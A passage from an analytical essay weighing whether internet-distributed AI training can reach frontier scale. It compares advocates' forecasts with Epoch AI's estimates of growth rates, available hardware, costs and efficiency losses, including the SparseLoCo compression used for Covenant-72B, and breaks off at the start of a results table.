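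Jake Brukhman is the most confident of the advocates. He also has a financial stake in the outcome, as founder and chief executive of CoinFund, a venture capital firm that invests in decentralised AI companies. His *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) argues that critics' objections have proved wrong one after another: first that training over the internet was impossible, then that it was too expensive, then that it was suitable only for small experiments. He compares data centres to the mainframes that personal computers displaced, and concludes that the only open question is when the gap will close.

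Brukhman also makes an economic argument. Open models cost a great deal to build and almost nothing to copy, so their developers are tempted to stop giving them away. He cites Alibaba, which has released three closed models in a row. A network that pays its contributors out of a model's earnings could take over from such companies. He also predicts that fields such as biology will want specialised models, which he says do not need a frontier company's resources. Both arguments are reasons to expect demand for internet-distributed training, but a network could meet that demand without matching the frontier.

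His evidence on scale is weaker. He cites Covenant-72B, which used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, and a Pluralis run from June 2026 that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of mixed graphics cards. The number of participants is impressive, but he gives no token count, and a model of that size would have to train on about 10 trillion tokens to match Covenant-72B's compute.

### How far known methods could go

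The engineering part of the advocates' case has held up well. Epoch AI estimates how much larger a run could get with existing techniques, starting from INTELLECT-1, whose nodes sent 8-bit numbers every 100 steps. If they sent 4-bit numbers instead, and only the most important quarter of them, traffic would fall eightfold, so the same connections could support a model eight times as large. Developers normally increase training text in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of the size, in this case 64-fold. Sending updates while training continues would allow the model to be twice as large, increasing compute another fourfold.

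Together, these steps would allow a run of 1.5e25 FLOP, about 256 times the size of INTELLECT-1 and about 30 times as much compute as Covenant-72B used. Epoch AI cautions that the techniques reduce quality somewhat and that nobody has tested all of them together at scale.

Covenant-72B is a partial test of this estimate. The model is 7.2 times as large as INTELLECT-1, close to the eightfold increase that compression should allow. Compute would have risen about 52-fold if the training text had grown in proportion, but it rose only eightfold because the model was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, barely more than INTELLECT-1. At the speed the network achieved, training on seven trillion tokens would have taken about 1.4 years. Compression allowed the larger model, as intended, but the network still had too few chips to train it quickly on that much text.

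### Who could build powerful AI

Jack Clark's interest in the subject is mainly political. After INTELLECT-1, he pointed out that a government can fairly easily find out who has 5,000 chips on a cloud service, but it is much harder to track everyone who has 100. Distributed training would let those people build a large model together. He also said that companies that cannot buy enough advanced chips because of export controls, such as China's DeepSeek, could pool the chips they have.

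A few months later, in *Import AI 409*, Clark wrote that the result could be a new kind of AI developer, a loose federation of organisations in different countries. If such federations could build the most powerful systems, governments would have more parties to deal with, and power over the technology would be less concentrated.

Clark (2026) estimates in *Import AI 439* that about five companies can now afford a competitive model, a number that may rise to ten. No university, government or independent group is training at the frontier. Clark calls decentralised training a "political technology" because it would let such groups pool their resources.

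Clark does not predict parity, however. In *Import AI 418*, Clark (2025) suspected that centralised training would always be better because it spends less time on communication. In January 2026 he thought internet-distributed runs would probably never use as much compute as the largest centralised ones, but that the consequences would grow as they came closer. After Covenant-72B, he imagined that many of the models on people's own devices would come from distributed training, while proprietary models trained on far more compute would run in the cloud. His own company, Anthropic, would have to compete with these federations, so he isn't a disinterested observer either. His political argument does not need parity, because a federation that stayed a few years behind the frontier could still build models that today only large companies can afford.

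### Extrapolating the trend

Brukhman is confident that the gap will close, based on figures from a December 2025 Epoch AI essay by Jaime Sevilla. Sevilla found that the compute used in the largest internet-distributed runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier runs was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet-distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

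Brukhman describes this as the distributed approach closing the gap at "roughly four times the rate" at which data centres are growing. The four is 20 divided by 5, and it means that the gap would shrink to a quarter of its size each year. Measured by doubling time, the distributed approach is growing less than twice as fast as data centres, because compute doubles every 2.8 months at 20-fold a year and every 5.2 months at fivefold.

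Brukhman uses Sevilla's growth rate but does not mention that Sevilla does not expect the trend to hold long enough for internet-distributed training to catch up. Sevilla thinks training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible but doubts that the networks will obtain the necessary chips this decade.

The arithmetic behind such forecasts is simple. Suppose the largest frontier run uses G times as much compute as the largest internet-distributed run. If internet-distributed runs grow d-fold each year and frontier runs grow f-fold, the gap shrinks by a factor of d ÷ f each year. It reaches 1 after t years, when (d ÷ f)ᵗ = G. Taking logarithms gives

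years to parity = ln(gap) / ln(internet growth ÷ frontier growth)

The table applies this to a gap of 1,000. Its three columns use Epoch AI's central estimate of frontier growth and the two ends of its 90 per cent confidence interval.

| Internet growth per year | Frontier grows 4-fold | Frontier grows 5-fold | Frontier grows 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 4.3 years | 5.0 years | 5.7 years |
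| 14-fold | 5.5 years | 6.7 years | 8.2 years |
| 10-fold | 7.5 years | 10 years | 13.5 years |
| 5-fold | 31 years | Never | Never |

Sevilla's five and a half years corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold, not 1,000-fold. This makes little difference because the formula uses the logarithm of the gap. If internet-distributed runs grow 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, doubling the gap adds only six months. The growth rates matter far more. Halving the internet rate to 10-fold doubles the wait, and halving it again means internet-distributed runs never catch up, because both would then grow at the same rate.

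Small changes in the frontier's growth rate also matter when the two rates are close. Internet-distributed runs growing fivefold a year would catch up in 31 years if the frontier grows fourfold a year, but never if it also grows fivefold. Epoch AI's interval for the frontier's growth rate includes both values.

The formula does not show how large the runs would have to become. Growing 20-fold a year for five years would multiply their compute by 3.2 million. Most of that increase would go into keeping up with the frontier, which would grow about 3,000-fold over the same period. Sevilla's most generous estimate of the room for growth, based on the money invested in Bitcoin mining, is 5,000-fold. At 20-fold a year, runs would use that up in less than three years and still be far behind the frontier.

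### Is the growth really 20-fold a year?

A 600,000-fold increase works out to 20-fold a year only if it took about 4.4 years, for example from early 2021 to mid-2025. If it took five years, the rate is 14-fold a year, and parity is 6.7 years away instead of 5.0. The 20-fold figure isn't necessarily a mistake, because a line fitted through many runs can give a different rate from a comparison of the first and last. But the estimated time to parity clearly depends on the choice of dates.

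The training compute of internet-distributed runs has grown much more slowly since INTELLECT-1. Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1 on 29 November 2024 (Prime Intellect, *INTELLECT 1 fp32*, 2024), and Covenant AI announced Covenant-72B on 10 March 2026 (BlockEden.xyz, *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, 2026). Training compute rose about eightfold in those 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year, which is no faster than frontier training compute has grown.

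The next table shows how the rate changes with the period. The third row assumes that the largest run in mid-2020 used between 1e17 and 1e18 FLOP. The last row assumes that nobody has completed a larger run than Covenant-72B since March 2026.

| Period | Increase in the largest run | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend, if the increase took 4.4 years | 600,000-fold | 20-fold |
| The same increase over five years | 600,000-fold | 14-fold |
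| Mid-2020 to March 2026 | 0.5–5 million-fold | 10- to 15-fold |
| November 2024 to March 2026 | 8-fold | 5-fold |
| November 2024 to December 2026 | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |

If internet-distributed runs had kept growing 20-fold a year after INTELLECT-1, the largest so far would have used about 2.5e25 FLOP. Covenant-72B used about a fiftieth of that.

An advocate can reasonably reply that a rate based on two runs means very little. Only a few groups attempt large internet-distributed runs, and each one takes months, so the record rises in occasional jumps. If a run ten times the size of Covenant-72B finished at the end of 2026, the rate since INTELLECT-1 would rise to about eightfold a year, comfortably above the frontier's. The average growth rate of internet-distributed training since 2020 also remains well above fivefold a year, whichever dates one chooses. Records at the frontier are sparse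 too, and the largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is still Grok 4, from 2025.

The early years account for nearly all of the long average. Between 2020 and INTELLECT-1, the largest run grew at least 60,000-fold, as a volunteer hobby became a project for funded companies with rented data-centre chips. Going from under an hour's work for one chip to several weeks' work for a hundred cost little by the AI industry's standards, but another 60,000-fold increase would be very hard to achieve. Covenant-72B used about 135 chips at a time, and a run of the same length with 60,000 times the compute would need about 8 million of them.

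The period since INTELLECT-1 is therefore a better guide to the next few years, despite the small number of runs. Growth may not have settled at fivefold or below, but anyone who forecasts parity by the early 2030s has to explain why it will speed up again, rather than simply extrapolate the earlier trend.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Clark has made two forecasts precise enough to check. In December 2024 he guessed that the first distributed training run for a model with 30 billion parameters would come by April 2025. Prime Intellect then launched INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion parameters, and Clark declared the prediction confirmed. That was a little generous, because he had made the guess while discussing models that Prime Intellect and Nous Research were training from scratch, whereas INTELLECT-2 was further training for a model that Alibaba had already built. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter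 model that Nous trained in 2025, fits the original forecast better.

Clark next predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. Covenant AI started training Covenant-72B in September 2025 and finished in early 2026. The forecast was right if the run only had to start by December, which is how Clark scored the first forecast, and narrowly wrong if it had to finish by then.

A Chinese experiment from June 2025 could also count, but only loosely. Clark reports that researchers from China Mobile and the start-up Zero Gravity Labs partly trained a 107-billion-parameter model on 20 servers, using a method based on DiLoCo. They limited the connections between servers to 1 gigabit per second to imitate slow internet links. Their method ran 357 times faster than plain data parallelism over the same links, but it reached a loss of 4.20, compared with 3.90 for plain data parallelism,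 so its perplexity was about a third higher. Clark noted that the experiment reduced the risk of training at this size, but that the researchers had not fully trained such a model.

Both of Clark's forecasts were good ones, but they concern parameters, which are easier to increase than compute, as the brief Orion-100B run shows.

Forecasts about capability have been less accurate. Prime Intellect aimed to train models at the level of o3, an advanced reasoning model from OpenAI, by the end of 2025, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). No internet-distributed model came close. One set of tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 was worse than the model it started from, although Kryś and colleagues say the cause may be reinforcement learning in general rather than training over the internet. Covenant-72B, which was finished after the deadline, performs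 like a data-centre model from 2023.

Jacob Steeves made the boldest promise in April 2026, when he announced a trillion-parameter model. According to The TAO Daily, he said his team would do in a month what had taken Covenant AI's team a year. BlockEden.xyz says the run was timed to coincide with the US financial regulator's review of a fund holding TAO, Bittensor's currency, so the run's backers had reasons to announce something large. By the usual rule of thumb, a conventional model of that size needs 20 trillion tokens and about 1.2e26 FLOP, a quarter of what Grok 4 used. That would take 54 years at the speed Covenant AI's network reached when training its 72-billion-parameter model, though a mixture-of-experts model would need less compute.

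Steeves's network has so far produced only the much smaller Teutonic-I. Its next model, a mixture of experts, has 110 billion parameters but uses only about 7.3 billion for each token. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes the starting version, which was untrained and had random parameters. To match Covenant-72B's training compute, contributors would have to train the new model on about 11 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Covenant-72B was trained on.

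## The case that it will run short of computers and money

Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI accepts most of the advocates' engineering argument and also thinks good software can cope with mixed hardware, unreliable machines and participants who cheat. But Sevilla thinks internet-distributed projects are unlikely to gather as much compute as a frontier developer this decade, even though their largest runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020.

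Templar was the largest active network for internet-distributed training in December 2025. Sevilla estimates its speed at 9e17 FLOP/s, which would make it about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The Covenant-72B run implies a speed of 7e16 FLOP/s, which would make it about 4,000 times slower.

### Three estimates of the available hardware

Nobody knows how many chips an open network could attract, so Sevilla looks at precedents. One is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to medical researchers who simulate how proteins fold. Early in the covid-19 pandemic it reached 2.43e18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. At that speed, a training run of 100 days would perform

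2.43e18 FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2e25 FLOP

This is roughly what developers used for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and other leading models of 2023 and 2024.

Bitcoin pays its participants, and it is much larger. Sevilla estimates the value of its hardware from the network's speed, about 943 exahashes per second (a hash is one guess at the puzzle that Bitcoin miners compete to solve, and an exahash is a billion billion hashes). The mining company IREN has told investors that it spends about $30 million to install each exahash per second, including buildings and power equipment. At that rate, installing the whole network would cost a little under $30 billion. The same money would build an AI data centre drawing about a gigawatt, which could do a training run of about 3e27 FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's.

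Sevilla also counts the world's existing AI chips, which in late 2025 had the combined computing power of about 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centres each had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, or less than 2 per cent of the total. Sevilla expects that open networks could reach only a fraction of this stock but does not estimate the fraction.

Sevilla concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. This range makes sense if a present-day network runs at about 1e17 FLOP/s, since Folding@home peaked at 24 times that speed and a gigawatt data centre runs at about 3,000 times that speed. Sevilla's own figure for Templar would leave room for only 3- to 300-fold growth. A larger network could also train for longer, so Sevilla estimates that a single run could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as the largest runs so far.

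According to Sevilla, this leaves room for three to six more years of rapid growth. That fits a growth rate of about fourfold a year, which is slower than the frontier's. At 20-fold a year, the networks would reach the limit in less than three years. Neither would be enough to match the frontier. If the networks reached 3e27 FLOP in late 2028 and frontier runs had kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, frontier runs would be about 30 times larger.

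The table compares these estimates with Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee that belongs to xAI, now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents since July 2026. Each run in the table lasts 100 days. The last two rows assume 8-bit numbers and chips that achieve 30 per cent of their peak speed, as Sevilla does for data centres.

| Hardware | Speed (FLOP/s) | FLOP in 100 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
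|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at full peak speed | 2.4e18 | 2e25 | 1/24 |
| Folding@home at 30 per cent of peak | 7e17 | 6e24 | 1/80 |
| A data centre for $30 billion | 3e20 | 3e27 | 6 times |
| 1 per cent of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 1.2e20 | 1e27 | 2 times |
| Colossus 2 | 6.5e20 | 5.6e27 | 11 times |

A single data centre thus passed the Bitcoin estimate within a year of its publication. Companies do not necessarily devote a whole data centre to one training run, so the last row shows Colossus 2's capacity rather than an actual training run.

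### Volunteers and home computers

Sevilla's estimate for Folding@home is generous because it assumes that the volunteers' machines would train at peak speed for 100 days, while data-centre chips achieve only about 30 per cent of theirs. At 30 per cent of peak speed, the run would total 6e24 FLOP. That is still 13 times as large as Covenant-72B, but even nine months at this speed would yield only about 1.7e25 FLOP.

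The volunteers' machines might perform more operations per second in AI training than they did for Folding@home, if their graphics cards are recent enough to benefit from lower precision. Protein simulations use more precise numbers than AI training does, and halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

Training a model also demands much more of a scattered network than SETI@home did, an earlier volunteer project that searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. Gensyn's *GPT@home* describes how each SETI@home participant received a separate batch of data and never had to communicate with the others. Machines that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates.

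Gensyn is building a network for training on scattered machines, so it has an incentive to be optimistic about volunteers. But it accepts that volunteer projects have a natural limit, because participants pay for the electricity and the wear on their computers themselves. It says Folding@home had 2 million devices at its peak. The 16,000 H100s that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model had a combined peak of 15.8 exaFLOPS (15.8e18 FLOP/s), or just under 1e15 FLOP/s each. At that rate, Folding@home's devices were equal to about 2,500 H100s, or one H100 for every 800 devices.

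The same conversion refutes a June 2026 claim that a quarter of the home computers in the United States would match all of Anthropic's chips. The claim puts the computers' combined speed at 2.5 exaFLOPS, which is again only about 2,500 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 842,000 to 1.7 million. The claim is wrong by a factor of nearly 500, and Anthropic has added many more chips since then.

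To match the computing power Anthropic had in December 2025, a network would need nearly a billion machines like those of Folding@home's volunteers. It would need far fewer good gaming computers. By the speeds that Pluralis's James Snewin quotes, about 28 Nvidia 3090 cards equal one H100, so 33 million 3090s would be enough in theory. By comparison, Pluralis trained its 7.5-billion-parameter model on about 1,700 consumer cards.

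Electricity would be a problem even if 33 million people agreed to take part. A 3090 draws up to 350 watts, so the 28 needed to match one H100-equivalent draw up to nearly 10 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, or about 0.86 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That figure leaves out cooling, but the home cards still need around ten times as much electricity for the same work.

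At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the 28 cards would cost about $1.50 an hour. Renting an H100-equivalent costs about $2.75 an hour, based on the $50 an hour that Steffen Cruz of Macrocosmos gives for eight B200s. Contributors' electricity would therefore use up more than half of what a network saved by not renting data-centre chips, before it paid them anything more or made up for slow connections. Newer gaming cards are more efficient, and some people have cheap power or want the heat in winter. Even so, Alexander Long's hope that home computers could compete on electricity costs looks unlikely to be met with cards of this generation.

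### Paying people to take part

Since Bitcoin miners' machines cannot train models, the $30 billion figure shows only how much equipment people will buy if a network pays them.

Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, is a closer precedent because people mined it on ordinary graphics cards until 2022. Gensyn reports that Ethereum mining at its peak used about 70 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 8 gigawatts on average, spread over several million cards. Five million cards as fast as a 3090 would equal nearly 180,000 H100s. At 30 per cent of their peak speed, they could have performed about 4.5e26 FLOP in 100 days, almost as much as training Grok 4 took.

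This is probably the best evidence that a paid network of home computers could reach frontier scale, or at least the frontier of 2025. The estimate is very rough. Most miners' cards were slower than a 3090, but there may have been more than 5 million of them, since 8 gigawatts shared among 5 million cards is 1.6 kilowatts each, far more than a gaming card draws. Mining also requires very little communication and works on slow cards with little memory. Gensyn itself warns that "not all compute is fungible".

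A training network would also need funding. Bitcoin and Ethereum paid miners in newly created coins, which had value because other people wanted to own them. Bittensor's TAO works the same way. Paying in new coins can attract hardware long before anyone buys the product, and Gensyn lists paying for supply without creating matching demand as the main danger. A network funded this way depends on the price of its currency, which can fall during a training run that lasts months.

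Training Covenant-72B would have cost roughly $1.6 million, assuming $50 an hour for each participant's eight B200s, an average of 16.9 participants, and about 80 days of training without interruptions at the network's average speed. At the same price per operation, a run as large as Grok 4's would cost about $1.7 billion. By comparison, Nous Research, one of the best-known companies in the field, was in talks in 2026 to raise $75 million.

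A frontier developer can easily afford $1.7 billion. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which is $1.7 billion every two weeks or so. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Even the $30 billion in Bitcoin's hardware is less than the capital cost of the single site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI puts at $35 billion. The largest cloud companies were on course for nearly $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), or $30 billion in just over two weeks.

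Better chips will reduce the cost of a given run only slowly. Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, whereas the compute used in frontier training runs has been doubling every five months. A network that waits for cheaper chips will afford last year's frontier run long before it can afford the current one.

### The chips that frontier developers do not use

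Advocates can reply that a network does not need new hardware, because the leading AI companies use only a minority of the chips that exist. This was true at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which 12 to 16 million were in operation. Epoch AI's later estimates for the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI) add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 to 51 per cent of those in operation.

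A tenth of the remaining 6 to 10 million would match the largest data centre in the world, and according to the table above, 1 per cent of all chips sold could in principle train a model twice the size of Grok 4. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, the total sold would pass 50 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2026, more than three times the 15.7 million in Sevilla's essay. These totals compare chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so they are only a rough guide to how well a mixed collection of chips would train a model.

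However, most of the remaining chips are already busy. Epoch AI thinks they mainly serve smaller developers of language models, companies that run open models for customers, and other kinds of AI, such as image generators and social media recommendation systems. Sevilla suggests that a significant fraction of the world's AI compute could be idle for long periods, but doesn't give a measurement. The idle fraction is the most important unknown that could favour the advocates. If a tenth of the chips outside the five companies were idle at any time, and their owners would lend them cheaply, there would be enough hardware for a frontier-sized run.

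Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. An open network would have to rent from these companies or rely on the other 29 per cent, which includes the data centres of xAI and of cloud companies that rent chips to the leading developers.

The leading developers are also taking a growing share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and keep growing fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, they will have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. The 2026 figures also suggest that their share is growing. Anthropic's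 spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the new capacity that chip makers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Older chips may be a more promising source, although for now other customers want them too. Developers of frontier models typically stop using a type of chip about four years after its release, and owners might then accept a low price for it. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so about 6.7 million H100-equivalents date from 2024 or earlier, which is six times the capacity of Colossus 2. Macrocosmos used older chips, single A100s, for its Orion-100B test.

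### Where spare chips go

An owner of idle chips can lend them to a training network or rent them to someone else, and demand from other renters has been high in 2026. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a graphics chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of the year, and thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens from AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. According to Axios, even record capital spending does not buy enough compute to meet demand.

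xAI itself is a telling example. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, its older data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic, together with part of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 opened in 2024, and Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium. If a two-year-old data centre can earn that much from a rival, a training network that pays in its own currency will struggle to get similar chips.

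Scarcity may last for some time, because chip makers can't expand quickly. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and three companies make most of the fast memory they use. Epoch AI thinks this memory was perhaps the tightest bottleneck in late 2025. The AI boom also makes home hardware more expensive. The same three companies supply memory for games consoles and phones, and the prices of both rose in 2025 because of demand from AI.

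The strongest developers have little reason to train over the internet because they can afford data centres with fast internal networks, which do the same work more efficiently. Google DeepMind invented DiLoCo and Meta has done much research on distributed training, but Sevilla thinks one of their main motives is to reuse older hardware and cope with breakdowns. He expects training over the internet to remain the work of smaller companies that specialise in it.

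Even those companies do not always train over the internet. After INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect returned to a central cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project that also used asynchronous reinforcement learning. Sevilla is optimistic about the result because the same software could later support larger runs over the internet. That may be right, since reinforcement learning is easier to distribute than pretraining. But Prime Intellect chose a central cluster when it wanted a better model, even though it already had the experience and software to distribute the work.

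Other developers who can pay market rates for chips can also usually rent them in a single data centre, which avoids the delays and losses of a slow network. Training over the internet saves money only if it uses chips that the rental market doesn't offer, such as gaming computers, small clusters with no regular customers, or machines with a few free hours between rentals. Covenant-72B used little hardware of this kind, because almost nobody has eight B200s sitting unused. Training over the internet could also appeal to people who are willing to pay extra for a model that no single company controls.

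### Data centres are growing too

In Epoch AI's records, the largest data centre had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 1.1 million in July 2026. The trend is 3.3-fold growth a year, or a doubling every seven months. The rate is uncertain because there are so few data points, and it could plausibly be anywhere between 2.3- and 5.1-fold. The last two rows of the table are projections.

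| Date | Largest data centre | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

Epoch AI expects no data centre with much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so networks have about a year in which the largest single site will hardly grow. If Templar grew fivefold in that year, the annual rate seen since INTELLECT-1, its actual speed would rise from 7e16 to 3.5e17 FLOP/s. Colossus 2 could still train nearly 2,000 times faster. By early 2028, if Hyperion opens on time, it could train at about 2e21 FLOP/s, seven times the speed of the data centre that Bitcoin's $30 billion would buy.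 Developers can also link several of their own sites to get past the limits of any one site.

Growth in frontier training compute may slow later. It has grown fivefold a year, faster than the largest data centres have grown, and developers can't sustain that rate indefinitely by training for longer or joining more sites together. Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as total chip production. For compute to keep growing fourfold a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated growth across the whole economy.

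Slower growth at the frontier would greatly help internet-distributed runs. If frontier compute grew 3.3-fold a year instead of fivefold, runs that grew tenfold a year would close a thousandfold gap in about six years instead of ten. Runs that grew fivefold a year would close it in about 17 years, whereas they would never catch up with a frontier that also grew fivefold. But in Epoch AI's scenario, the frontier slows because a few companies have already taken most of the chips, so the networks would have to grow tenfold a year using the chips that were left.

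A fall in investment would be more favourable to internet-distributed projects. Epoch AI points out that nothing guarantees rapid growth in capital spending after 2026. If demand for AI disappointed investors, data centres could have millions of chips without customers, and some owners would accept very low prices for them. But clusters in a single building would also become cheap, so smaller developers might rent those instead.

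## How much computation is lost when training is spread over many sites

A network of scattered sites would train a model more slowly than a frontier data centre with the same number of chips. Its chips would sit idle while updates crossed the internet. Each operation would also contribute less to training, because the nodes' copies of the model diverge between exchanges and the updates they send are imprecise.

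Idle time makes a run longer without changing its training compute. A run with 80 per cent utilisation takes a quarter longer than one without pauses, but performs the same number of FLOP. Lost learning is harder to see, because the chips do all the work and the model still ends up only as good as one that took less compute in a data centre. A rough formula combines the two losses:

effective speed = computing speed × utilisation ÷ learning penalty

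The learning penalty is how many times as much FLOP a distributed run needs to reach the same quality as a centralized run. Developers can often reduce the time nodes spend waiting by having them exchange smaller or less frequent updates, but this raises the penalty because the nodes are less closely synchronized.

### How Covenant-72B compressed its updates

DiLoCo reduces traffic by having nodes exchange updates rarely. Covenant AI used a variant called SparseLoCo, which also makes each update much smaller. Suppose θ is the shared model at the start of a round, θᵢ is node i's copy after it has trained alone for 30 steps, and eᵢ is a store of changes that the node has not yet sent. As Lidin and colleagues describe it, the node computes

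Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

sᵢ = Q(Top-k(β × eᵢ + Δᵢ))

new eᵢ = β × eᵢ + Δᵢ − sᵢ

In words, the node adds its latest changes, Δᵢ, to the unsent ones, which it first shrinks slightly (β is 0.95). Top-k keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Q rounds the remaining numbers so that each fits into 2 bits, which allows only four different values. The node sends the result, sᵢ, and stores everything it left out, including the rounding errors, for the next round. All the nodes then apply the same average update:

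new θ = θ − α × (average of the sᵢ)

Here α is the outer step size, which was 1 for most of the run.

Top-k works on blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps 64 from each. The node also has to send the position of each number it keeps, which takes 12 bits because 2¹² is 4,096. The saving for one block is therefore

(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × (2 + 12) bits) = 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

The positions take up six times as much space as the numbers. A perfect code would need about 7.4 bits per position and raise the saving to nearly 220-fold, but Lidin and colleagues found that coding schemes close to this limit added too much overhead. The nodes also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, so each one sent about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent a full 32-bit gradient at every step. The saving for INTELLECT-1 was 400-fold.

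A node can leave 63 of every 64 numbers unsent and still train a good model because it stores the unsent changes. If a parameter moves by one unit in the same direction every round but never makes the top 64, its stored change grows from 1 to 1.95 to 2.85 and would eventually approach 20. At some point it is large enough to send. A parameter that moves back and forth builds up almost no stored change, so the node rarely sends it.

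This compression loses some information, so Lidin and colleagues' description of it as compression without information loss is a little too strong. The stored changes shrink by 5 per cent each round, so half of an unsent change is gone after about 14 rounds, or roughly five hours of the Covenant-72B run.

### Time spent waiting

The table compares INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B with a smaller test of SparseLoCo. All the figures come from Lidin and colleagues, whose number for INTELLECT-1 is slightly lower than the 83 per cent its developers reported. Each node had eight chips.

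| Run | Parameters | Nodes | Steps between exchanges | Computing per round | Exchange per round | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10B | 14 | 100 | 38 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 82% |
| SparseLoCo test | 8B | 15 | 30 | 4.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 96% |
| Covenant-72B | 72B | 20 | 30 | 20 minutes | 70 seconds | 94.5% |

INTELLECT-1 lost nearly a fifth of its time to waiting. Covenant-72B lost about a twentieth, although its model was seven times as large and its nodes exchanged updates after fewer steps.

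The Covenant-72B figure needs a caveat, because the reported connection speeds do not fit the reported exchange time. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Their compression figures imply that each node's update is about 2 gigabytes, and every node has to download the updates of up to 19 others. Downloading 19 updates at the speed limit would take about ten minutes, but the reported exchange time is 70 seconds. For the 8-billion-parameter test, the same arithmetic gives about 49 seconds of downloading, but the reported exchange time is 12 seconds.

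The times would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which are eight times larger than megabits per second. The nodes would then have had connections of about 4 gigabits per second, which is plausible for servers with eight B200s but much faster than ordinary home internet. If the limits were in megabits, utilisation would have been closer to 65 per cent.

Each node downloads every other accepted node's update separately, so its downloads grow in proportion to the number of nodes and would reach about 2 terabytes per round with 1,000 nodes. A central server could instead average the updates and send every node the result. This combined update would be much less sparse than the separate ones, because different nodes report different parameters. If it covered the whole model at 4 bits per number, it would take up 36 gigabytes, about as much as 19 separate updates do now.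 A larger network is therefore possible, but it would need a different way of sharing updates from the one Covenant AI tested, and would probably rely more on a central operator.

### How drift between copies affects learning

The best measurements of the learning penalty come from Google. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo. The DiLoCo runs used one, two, four or eight copies of the model, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. The methods being compared trained on the same number of tokens, about 20 per parameter. For each combination of size and method, they tried many learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best result. They then used the patterns in these results to choose settings for models of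 4 and 10 billion parameters, with up to four copies.

The table shows the loss with ordinary data parallelism and the percentage by which it was higher or lower with DiLoCo. Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text (perplexity is its exponential), so a positive percentage means DiLoCo did worse.

| Parameters | Loss, data parallelism | DiLoCo, 2 copies | DiLoCo, 4 copies | DiLoCo, 8 copies |
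|---|---|---|---|---|
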